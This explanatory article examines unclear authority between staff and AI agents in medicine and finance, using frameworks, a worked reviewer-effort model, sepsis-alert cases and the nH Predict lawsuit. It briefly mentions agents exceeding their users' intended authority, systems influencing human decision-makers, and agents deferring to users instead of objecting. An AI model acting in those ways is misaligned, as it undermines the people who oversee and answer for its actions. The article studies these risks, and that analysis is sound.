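# Unclear authority between people and AI agents in medicine and finance

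## What authority means when people and AI agents share work

Hospitals, health insurers, banks and brokers have begun to give AI agents parts of jobs that only staff used to do. An AI agent is a system that can act through software tools or records as well as give advice. For example, it can change an order, close an alert or place a trade. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or take an action. An organisation can install an agent, which determines what the software is able to do, without deciding what the agent is allowed to do or what the clinician or loan officer working with it is allowed to do about its actions.

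*Agentic AI in Dermatology* describes agents at Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana, that continuously review primary care providers' patient lists, and plans at Duke Health for cardiology agents that handle scheduling requests on their own. Greg Ruppert is an executive at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists the kinds of agent that American brokers are starting to explore, including agents that analyse the market, form a trading strategy and execute the transactions, with varying amounts of human oversight. He begins with the older meaning of "agent", a person authorised to act for someone else. Calling software an agent does not give it that authorisation. Among the risks Ruppert identifies is that an agent acts beyond the scope and authority its user intended.

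### Decision support and AI agents

Decision support is software that advises a person, who then decides and acts. Examples include programs that warn a doctor about two drugs that interact badly or suggest a diagnosis. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) distinguishes this software from agents by whether it only recommends an action or also carries it out. Older systems mostly stop at warnings and recommendations, while agents can query records, run calculations and work through a task in several steps. US rules on medical software use a similar idea of advice. To avoid regulation as a medical device, software must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support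 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Medical papers define "agent" in different ways. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it has any one of four features: it works in several steps, calls outside tools, keeps a memory of the task, or coordinates several modules. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, requires much more, including planning towards a goal and adapting to intermediate results, and treats the degree of human control as a separate matter. Neither definition depends on whether the system can change anything. A program that searches a patient's record in six steps and then writes a paragraph is an agent under Xu and colleagues' definition, but in terms of authority it is still giving advice. The kidney specialists Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial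 Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, make a distinction that is more relevant here: chatbots lack the authority to act, whereas clinical agents propose or execute actions within a permitted scope. One product can fill both roles within a minute, drafting a note and then filing an order.

### Authority, access, accountability and liability

An agent whose login opens an ordering system may still lack permission to order. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses three symbols to separate what an agent can do from what it may do. *K* is everything the agent can technically do, given its model, tools and credentials. *R* is its assigned role. *A* is the ceiling of authority declared by its principal, the person or firm it acts for. The agent's effective authority at any moment lies within *A*, and neither a larger *K* nor a more senior *R* can raise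 that ceiling. The paper's example is a research agent that could build a valid request to a broker but is not permitted to place the order.

An agent's mandate is the set of stated limits on its actions, including tasks, amounts, data and time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The paper separates this temporary right from ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it. When the trading window closes, the agent loses its right to trade, but Alice is still responsible for whatever it bought.

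*Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contract that fixes who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. It would also let an employee's assistant inherit the employee's right to read documents, which seems reasonable for reading. But an oncologist's assistant that inherited everything in the oncologist's account could also sign prescriptions, so it matters that the same paper calls for agents to have their own identities and not impersonate users. Careful permissions still leave a gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that a system can have access beyond its authorisation and can also simply influence the person who holds the right to decide.

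Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Liability is the narrower, legal responsibility to pay for harm or suffer a sanction over it. A pharmacist may have to explain a near miss to a safety committee even though nobody has a legal claim, and a hospital may pay a settlement without any individual explaining what happened. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, and the recipient can be a human or an AI. By the definition above, the transfer of accountability to software is doubtful, because an agent can produce a log of its reasons but has no professional licence that could be revoked.

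### Five questions for any arrangement

A hypothetical case illustrates most of these distinctions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) imagines an AI system in a cancer service that drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidney function is falling. The draft looks plausible but may miss local protocols, recent dose changes or the trend in the blood tests. Suppose also that the kidneys clear the drug, so last month's safe dose could be toxic now, and that the system is an agent that places its draft in the ordering software. An oncologist signs the order, a pharmacist checks it and a nurse starts the infusion. The hospital then has five questions to answer.

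1. Who may propose a dose? The agent may, and presumably so may a pharmacist who has noticed the trend in the blood tests.
2. Who may decide? For Pan and colleagues it has to be the physician. They put chemotherapy dosing among the tasks that a hospital should not delegate at all, with AI supplying "information or options only".
3. Who may carry the decision out? The pharmacy prepares the drug and the nurse gives it, but the agent's ability to file orders makes it part of this step too.
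4. Who may stop it? This right can be wider than the right to decide. A nurse who may not choose a dose can still have the right to hold one.
5. Who must answer afterwards? Pan and colleagues divide accountability by operational control: physicians answer for their judgment in the particular case, the hospital for testing and monitoring the system locally, and the developer for the model's design and its known limitations.

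Their division is a proposal, partly meant to keep liability for system failures from piling up on doctors, and the law might divide things differently. Naming who may stop the infusion is also not enough. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs adequate information, competence and time, along with a practical ability to refuse.

### Degrees of delegation and roles for the user

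Scales for dividing work between people and machines are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses only four levels. In lending, an agent that *assists* retrieves the applicant's credit data, and one that *recommends* suggests loan terms. An agent that *acts with approval* issues terms after a person has approved them, and one that *acts autonomously* approves, denies or prices the loan itself.

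The same model can be used in all four, but Han argues that the bank must be able to prove more in some than in others. If the agent only summarises the file, a human reviewer makes the lending decision and the bank can ask that person about it. If the agent denies the loan, the bank needs records good enough to explain and reconstruct the denial months later. Han concludes that an agent may be able to price and approve commercial loans well, but the bank can defend letting it do so only where such records exist.

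Han's scale describes what the agent does, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five roles to describe what is left for the user to do. The last column shows rough matches with Han's degrees.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control | Nearest degree in Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for the user | Runs the whole workflow | Assist or recommend |
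| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan; can take over the agent's tasks at any time | None |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps without being able to take over | None |
| Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses | Act with approval |
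| Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch | Act autonomously |

People and agents mix most in the two roles without a counterpart. In the chemotherapy case, an agent that treats the oncologist as a consultant would ask whether she prefers to cut the dose, delay the treatment or change the drug. An agent that treats her as an approver would show her one figure and ask her to approve it. She signs in both cases, but she decides much more in the first.

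Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They also separate it from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. For example, a program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five roles to regulated work. They argue that autonomy and agency have to be set together, so that an agent can do less when people have less chance to correct its errors. Their agency scale runs from reasoning over supplied text to making committed changes in official records, such as payments and final submissions.

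The same role names can mean different things in different scales. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" and "collaborator" for the human's roles, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces another scale that uses them for the AI's. Feng and colleagues' observer has no control except the off-switch, while Safin and Balta's observer can intervene. A hospital policy that says "the physician acts as consultant" should therefore state which scale it uses.

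A bigger difficulty is that Han leaves out much of what a hospital has to settle, and so do Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. On a cancer ward, a junior doctor might make the request, while the oncologist, the pharmacist and the nurse each hold some later right over the same dose. They could all know that "the user" is an approver and still not know who that is.

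In any role, a person's basic means of control is overriding the AI system, which means rejecting or reversing what it recommended or did. How much an override can undo depends on the action. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A person can quickly cancel a pending order but cannot override a drug that is already in the patient's blood. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. Safin and Balta use the word more narrowly, for a pause that the agent initiates when, for example, its inputs contradict each other. They contrast this with a checkpoint, which halts the work at the same step every time.

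Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. The US Food and Drug Administration considers this bias more likely when software offers a single answer than when it offers a list, according to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022). A drafted dose is a single answer. Sidley objects that adding improbable options just to make a list could do more harm than good.

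### Four forms of unclear authority

Authority is unclear when the people on a ward can't say who may propose, decide on, carry out or stop an action, and who answers for it, or when they give conflicting answers. A wrong dose can also reach a patient because the model misreads a laboratory value, the screen hides the date of the test, or the pharmacy has too few staff to check properly. Changing who has authority would fix none of these problems, and authority could still be unclear after they were fixed.

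Sometimes a necessary task is assigned to no one. For example, an oncologist signs a dose on Monday, and a pharmacist checks it that afternoon against the day's blood test. On Wednesday, two hours before the infusion, a new result shows that the patient's kidney function has dropped again. The hospital has rules for signing and checking doses, but none for results that arrive between the check and the infusion. The AI agent receives the result and could put the order on hold, but no one has authorized it to. The nurse knows that the agent monitors lab results and, seeing no warning, assumes there is no problem.

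Two people can also have authority over the same decision. Suppose an oncologist has the right to set a dose, and a separate kidney protocol gives the pharmacist the right to reduce it. The agent sends its draft to both. The pharmacist cuts the dose by a quarter, then the oncologist, who wants full strength because the tumour is responding, accepts the original figure. Both have acted within their rights, and the patient gets whichever dose came last. If each had waited for the other, the outcome would have looked the same as if nobody had authority, but the hospital would still need a different fix, which is to rank the two rights that already exist.

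The written rule can also differ from practice. A policy may say that the oncologist decides the dose, but if she signs thirty drafts in a few minutes at the end of a full clinic and has not changed one for months, the agent is in effect setting it. Economists would say that she has formal authority and the agent has real authority. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping, and they note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed has similar risks to one that needs none. Practice can also give people authority that no policy grants them. An experienced nurse may hold infusions on her own judgment, with everyone's tacit consent, but her replacement will not know that this power exists.

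Finally, authority can shift without notice. Suppose a vendor's update sends drafts that used to wait for the oncologist's signature straight to the pharmacy if they differ from the previous dose by less than ten per cent. In Safin and Balta's terms, the update has removed a checkpoint and moved the oncologist from approver towards observer, though she may still believe she approves every dose. If the patient's kidneys fail slowly, each dose change may be small enough to skip review, and no doctor sees the full series of changes. For banks, Han proposes renewing an agent's authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence materially changes, because an outside provider can alter the system even when the bank changes nothing.

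Some shifts are desirable. Pan and colleagues want a task to move into a more restrictive class when the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete, so the falling kidney function could change who must review the agent's work. That seems sensible, but it depends on somebody telling the pharmacist and the nurse that the task has changed class.

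## How unclear authority could cause errors, delay and distrust

An oncologist who signs thirty drafted doses in a few minutes could change any of them, but economists have explained why she might sensibly change none. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project. Neither knows at the start which projects are good, but each can put effort into finding out. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because at least one project would be a disaster and she might pick it if she chose blindly.

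The subordinate therefore has real authority whenever he knows more than she does and wants roughly what she wants. She can still overrule him, but she has no grounds for it. How often she ends up in this position depends on how hard she looks. In the simplest version of the model, she checks up to the point where

(1 − *q*) × *B* = the cost of a little more checking.

Here *B* is how much the right project is worth to her, and *q* is the chance that the subordinate would have brought her that project anyway. As the subordinate improves, *q* rises and she checks less. Overload also reduces checking, because she has less attention to spare. Urgency does too, and when waiting would do harm and the subordinate is usually right, she approves without looking.

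Aghion and Tirole argue that this loss of control has a benefit. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has little reason to investigate, so staff show more initiative when their boss is too busy to overrule them often. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best when its managers supervise more people than looks efficient. But the benefit depends on the subordinate being a person, because an AI agent does not read charts less carefully after an oncologist rejects its dose. A hospital that puts software in the subordinate's place still loses control but gains no extra initiative.

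### Why a better AI can weaken checking

A hospital then has to worry about how much effort the human makes. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans consider an organisation that can give a decision to either an AI or a person. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the organisation also has to motivate the person to learn about the case. They find that when the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with the person. It also has reason to spend less on making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased one. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of people making too little effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

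Few hospitals could defend keeping an AI mediocre so that doctors stay attentive, but the effort problem arises even if nobody designs the AI with it in mind. A loan officer who has opened five hundred files and found every recommendation sound learns that opening the next one will probably be a waste of time. This differs from automation bias, which later experiments measure, because the loan officer may be judging the odds correctly. She checks too little only from the point of view of the bank and the borrower, who bear most of the loss when she misses an error.

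### A worked example

The following model is this reference's own illustration. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's condition, and its numbers are invented.

An AI gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer looks at the decisions and catches a share *e* of the errors. When an error gets through, she expects to answer for a share *s* of the loss. Her cost of checking rises with the square of *e*, which means that catching the second half of the errors costs three times as much as catching the first half. She then does best for herself by choosing

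*e* = 10 × *s* × *p*.

The 10 is the ratio of the loss from an error to the cost of checking. The share of all decisions with an uncaught error is *p* × (1 − *e*).

| Who checks | AI's error rate (*p*) | Share of the loss each answers for (*s*) | Share of errors caught | Undetected errors, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8% | 1 | 80% | 1.6% |
| One reviewer | 4% | 1 | 40% | 2.4% |
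| One reviewer | 2% | 1 | 20% | 1.6% |
| One reviewer | 8% | 0.5 | 40% | 4.8% |
| Two reviewers who ignore each other's checking | 8% | 0.5 | 64% | 2.9% |
| Two reviewers who count on each other | 8% | 0.5 | 49% | 4.1% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 8% to 4%, undetected errors rise from 1.6% to 2.4%, because the reviewer goes from catching four in five errors to catching two in five. Undetected errors peak at 2.5%, when the AI's error rate is 5%. The AI's error rate has to fall below 2% before patients are better off than they were with the 8% version and an alert reviewer.

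Unclear accountability affects the result through *s*. If a reviewer expects half of any blame to go to someone else, undetected errors triple from 1.6% to 4.8%. Adding a second reviewer who expects the same lowers the rate only to 2.9%, which is still worse than one fully accountable reviewer. That figure applies only if each reviewer works as if the other did not exist. If each knows how much the other will catch and reduces their own effort accordingly, 4.1% of errors get through. If both are fully accountable but still rely on each other in this way, 2.5% get through, which is still more than with one fully accountable reviewer.

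Aghion and Tirole find the same pattern when several owners share a firm's profit. Each owner leaves some of the monitoring to the others, and under the assumptions about effort above, total monitoring falls. They also show when the pattern reverses. Suppose a pharmacist and a nurse can each catch 40% of errors with almost no effort, and neither could catch more by trying harder. One alone would leave 4.8% undetected and both together would leave 2.9%, so a second check is worth having.

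Reviewers may also have different priorities, as when the pharmacist worries about the kidneys and the oncologist about the tumour. Aghion and Tirole note that such a conflict can make a veto more likely, and can also give each party more reason to investigate for herself. Overlapping authority could therefore both delay a dose and improve the checking.

The main result depends on several assumptions, including that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate and adjusts to it at once. If habit or a fixed procedure kept her catching 80% of errors after the rate fell to 4%, errors would get through in only 0.8% of decisions. A better screen that halved the work of checking would have the same effect. Many nurses also check because they care about the patient, whatever they expect to answer for, which keeps *e* above some minimum. However, more errors could get through because those a better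 AI still makes may be harder to spot, and because two reviewers misled by the same chart will tend to miss the same things. The model treats all errors as equally bad and ignores correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly rejects. It also fails when *p* exceeds 10%, because a fully answerable reviewer would then have to catch more than 100% of errors.

Even so, the formula helps separate the causes of errors. A bad model raises *p*. A bad interface or a shortage of staff makes checking harder, which lowers the 10. Unclear accountability lowers *s*. Halving the 10 does as much damage as halving *s*, so a hospital that only counts undetected errors can't tell an understaffed pharmacy from one where nobody knows who is responsible for the dose.

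### The responsibility gap and its critics

Reviewers' expectations about what they will have to answer for depend on what happens after an error, which may also be unsettled. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the user by setting out what the machine will do. If a candle in normal use burns the house down, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that changes its own rules while it runs fits neither case, because the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the user can't control it.

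One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers built it to hardly ever miss a cancer, which meant that it would tell some healthy people they have one. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, since he made the best trade-off available and everyone knew the program's limits. An expert could confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

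Hospitals now buy the machine and keep the expert, so his gap should be narrower there than he feared. It would be widest for an agent that earns enough to cover its own server costs and keeps running after its owner has died. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines such an agent and suggests copying maritime law, under which a court can arrest and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. A dosing agent on a cancer ward is very different, because somebody bought it and somebody switched it on.

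Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover learning machines. Matthias's argument also faces an objection on its own terms. A hospital can't predict each output of its agent, but it controls whether to use the agent, for which patients, and with how much checking. Matthias partly anticipates this by allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous product without proper warnings, but he adds that there may have been no safer alternative. That reply is weak for a hospital whose pharmacists did the same job by hand the year before, because the hospital had another way to do it.

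A better reply concedes that someone can be held accountable. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) accepts that organisations can and should be liable for what their agents do, but focuses on when that liability takes effect. A human operator knows before she acts that she could lose her job over a bad decision, whereas an AI system has no job to lose. Liability can affect what the agent does only if the organisation has already turned it into limits, reviews and records. Otherwise it takes effect after the harm. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and writes mainly about scientific computing, but the reasoning also applies to a brokerage or a hospital ward.

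For hospitals and banks, the critics seem right that someone can fairly be held responsible. But finding out who may take a long time, particularly if the hospital, the vendor and the doctor never agreed on it beforehand. To a patient's family, that delay would feel like a responsibility gap, whether or not philosophers would call it one.

### Blame for the nearest person

Someone may also get the blame very quickly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for automated systems they had limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the human closest to it.

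Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. It later came out that the pipe that set off the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and that managers had kept the reactor running anyway. A television documentary twenty years later still blamed the operators.

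Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Their authority was also fairly clear, since they could overrule the automatic system and did, but they lacked a gauge. By the standards of the worked example, this was a failure of interface and maintenance, so the case is evidence about who gets blamed afterwards, not about harm from unclear authority. Elish also chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. But the case does suggest that blaming someone quickly can slow accountability, because an organisation that already has a culprit is under less pressure to explain what its managers and suppliers did.

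Disagreement about what counts as an agent may give everyone else another excuse, according to Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. They interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install, study or use healthcare AI between August and December 2025. Developers mostly defined an agentic system by its planning, memory and use of tools. People closer to the clinic used the term more for automating a workflow in fixed steps, and some would not call today's products agentic. One researcher described them as "0% autonomous".

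Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that these shifting definitions let each party place responsibility elsewhere. The developer claims to have supplied only a tool, the hospital says the system was marketed as autonomous, and the clinician is liable whether or not she followed the advice. Responsibility is then spread so widely that "it effectively belongs to no one". They want regulators to make vendors disclose how much autonomy a system is designed to have in operation, alongside how much they advertise.

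The interviews support only part of this. They are good evidence that people use the word differently, but they relied on what participants reported, and the researchers did not observe a dispute after a failure, where the shifting would be visible. Patients, administrators and regulators were also poorly represented in the sample. The argument has a tension too, because if the clinician is liable regardless, responsibility does belong to someone. Possibly the clinician has to face the consequences, while nobody feels obliged to explain why the software did what it did. The clinician would then be blamed quickly, as Elish describes, while the hospital would wait a long time for the explanation it needs to prevent a repeat.

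### Errors that somebody notices but does not report

Even a reviewer who sees the problem may keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where it describes large differences in capability, experience and authority that hinder communication. Medical researchers have also used it to study errors in how senior doctors supervise. A senior person may overestimate what a junior knows and give incomplete instructions. The junior may also notice that an instruction is wrong but be afraid to say so.

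Tomašev and colleagues expect that an AI agent handing out work may overrate whoever receives it. They also expect that an agent receiving work may be reluctant to object, because models tend to please users and follow instructions. They connect this reluctance with the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. When a task passes down a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can persist to the end because no single request looks bad enough to question. The researchers propose building agents that can recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous enough to query.

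A nurse on a ward may keep quiet about a dose that looks wrong to her if it comes from a system she believes knows more pharmacology than she does and the oncologist has signed it. She takes the system's recommendation and the signature for two independent opinions. But if the oncologist signed because she trusted the system, her signature does not add a second opinion.

Unclear authority makes it harder for a nurse to speak up. With a written right to hold an infusion, she can do so without first winning an argument about the dose. If she doesn't know whether she has that right, objecting means claiming a power that her seniors may deny. But clear authority can also silence people. Tomašev and colleagues recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible actions, such as executing a trade. This is a sensible way to keep an agent from acting alone, but it could also discourage a junior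 trader from pointing out a mistake. Clear authority helps people speak up only if those with the least rank have a clear right to stop an action.

### How staff and patients lose trust

DeBardeleben describes trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and limited the risk. He points out that a patient who trusts a doctor is partly trusting the hospital, the profession and the law behind the doctor. An AI agent has no standing of its own and depends on the same backing. If the hospital can't tell a patient who may stop the agent or who is responsible for it, the patient has less reason to trust it, even if it makes no more errors than before.

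Clinicians have a more direct reason for distrust, since they may be blamed for an agent's errors. In the interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, clarity about liability was one of several things that shaped trust, along with reliability, understandable reasoning, fit with the daily workflow and openness about commercial motives. A professor of biomedical engineering, not himself a surgeon, said that a surgeon may distrust a tool because surgeons are "on the hook" for the result. A doctor who thinks she will take the blame for an agent's error has reason to redo its work herself or stop using it, and either can delay treatment.

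Tomašev and colleagues describe trust in automation as fragile, because people quickly withdraw it after an unexpected failure. If nobody explains the failure, staff can't tell whether anyone has fixed the cause, and their trust may not come back. A pharmacist is right to stop relying on an agent that is often wrong. But distrust does harm when it has nothing to do with how often the agent is wrong, because patients then lose the benefit of sound advice.

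### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What should happen if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A better AI weakens checking | Reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as those errors become rarer | The share stays level as the AI improves |
| Divided answerability | Reviewers who believe that they alone will answer catch more errors than reviewers who expect to share the blame | Both groups catch the same share |
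| Conflicting rights over one decision | Orders wait longer, and each party investigates more for itself | Orders move as fast as under a single decision-maker |
| Responsibility gap | After a failure the facts are known, but no person or organisation can fairly answer for it | Someone who had enough control accepts responsibility once the facts are in |
| Moral crumple zone | The nearest person gets most of the blame even when she had little control | Blame shrinks in step with her control |
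| Shifting definitions of "agentic" | Vendor and hospital describe the same product differently after a failure, and agreeing on its autonomy beforehand shortens the dispute | Disputes last as long where they had agreed |
| Authority gradient | Staff noticed the error and kept quiet, and a written right to stop makes them speak up more | Staff never noticed the error |
| Distrust from unclear authority | At equal error rates, people use the AI less where nobody clearly answers for it | Use depends only on the error rate |

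Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate, and correcting for proposals the subordinate withholds because he knows the boss would refuse them. The count needs a similar correction for software that its vendor has tuned towards what reviewers approved in the past. It is also ambiguous, which affects most of the table. A pharmacist who overrides one dose in a thousand may be working with an excellent agent, or may have stopped checking. To tell which, a researcher has to know how often she overrides the agent when it is wrong. To attribute a low figure to unclear authority, the researcher also has to compare staff who have the same model, screen and amount of time.

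## Reported failures in hospitals, health insurance and trading

Reports of failures almost never include a comparison group, but they can give a sequence of events, including who noticed the problem, who had the right to stop it, and how long everyone took. The quality of this evidence varies a lot. The hospital cases rely on nurses' own accounts, the insurance case on court papers from a dispute that no judge or jury has decided, and the trading cases on regulators' reconstructions, some of which time events to the second.

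### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so hospitals use software to look for early signs of it in patients' records. In June 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the story, an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, but she followed the sepsis protocol. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to do so whenever the software flagged a patient, and she needed a physician's approval to override it.

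A physician officially had the final say, but Beebe had to consult one only if she wanted to override the alert. She could follow it without asking anyone. The *Journal*'s report also raised the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses who decide wrongly. Suppose a nurse is 90% sure that an alert is false. If she would be blamed for missing sepsis in the one case in ten where the patient has it, but not for needlessly treating the other nine, complying is always the safest choice for her, and what she knows about the patient doesn't affect the care.

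The rule is defensible because missing a case of sepsis is usually far worse than acting on a false alarm, and a nurse who feels sure can still be wrong. If a doctor could answer within a minute or two, the rule would do little harm. People outside the hospital can't tell from one nurse's account how long the wait would have been, or how often nurses who disagreed with the software turned out to be right.

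Beebe knew the rule, so her case fits the gap between formal and real authority better than it fits unclear authority. If she was right about the leukaemia, a better model would also have avoided the conflict. Scientific American describes a different monitoring tool at UC Davis Health, the BioButton, a sensor that patients in the bone marrow transplant unit wore on the chest from 2023. Nurses found its frequent alerts hard to interpret, and Beebe found little in them to act on. Giving nurses more power to override such alerts would help, but it would not make the alerts more informative.

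Mayo Clinic Platform recounts a dispute over an AI alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The alert indicated that a patient in the emergency department was developing sepsis, and staff told a nurse, Adam Hart, to give her intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but Hart still refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead.

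The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* lists the episode as a "potentially inappropriate" treatment that a clinician's intervention averted. If the account is accurate, the right person did make the decision, but only because he or she was close enough to hear the argument once it got loud. Hart had a reason to stop and the charge nurse had the higher rank, but neither seems to have had a quick, agreed way to ask a doctor to decide.

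The software may matter less here than it appears to. A charge nurse could give the same order from a paper checklist, and hospitals had rigid sepsis protocols before they had AI alerts. But the alert seems to have added a reason to treat the question as settled. Hart had to justify himself even though he, unlike the software, had examined the patient.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that cover older Americans in place of government-run Medicare. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing facility, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to project how long the patient will need to stay. Former patients and the estates of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023, alleging that the company used the program to deny care in breach of their insurance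 agreements.

UnitedHealth promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract, Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. He threw out several of their other claims because federal law displaced them. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, and not directly on whether the decisions were medically right, which makes the case an unusually direct legal test of authority.

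The dispute is over who made the decisions in practice. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, said nH Predict is a guide for informing families and care providers about what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites reporting by the health news site STAT on internal documents. According to STAT, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected.

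If STAT's report is right, both sides could be partly correct. A physician might review and sign every denial, as UnitedHealth's documents promise, and the projection might still determine the outcome because employees had a target, and 1% of a 20-day projection is less than five hours. The physician would then hold formal authority, while real authority would lie with the managers who chose the target and the program that produced the projection. UnitedHealth proposed to start the exchange of evidence with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" for the named patients, but the court refused to split the case that way.

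In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who recommend what care to cover. The company must also produce documents on whether the designers of nH Predict meant the program to replace physicians' decisions, and on what its internal AI Review Board did about the program. The judge did not require it to produce the program's source code, underlying data or medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about who deferred to the program than about how accurate it was.

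The parties agree on few facts about individual patients. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 and that his records show a fractured leg and ankle. It also accepts that he had physical therapy in early July, that someone appealed a denial of coverage on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the care he received afterwards. It denies the central allegations. No court has found that nH Predict decided Lokken's case or anyone else's, and the magistrate judge expressly left that question for later.

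The lawsuit against UnitedHealth has moved slowly. The company missed a deadline of 30 March 2026 for producing documents and got another month, saying that some records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and set an estimated trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027, more than five and a half years after Lokken went into hospital. On 1 September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge moved one of the plaintiffs' deadlines to October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest, so the trial may be later still. As of early September 2026, the court had not certified a class.

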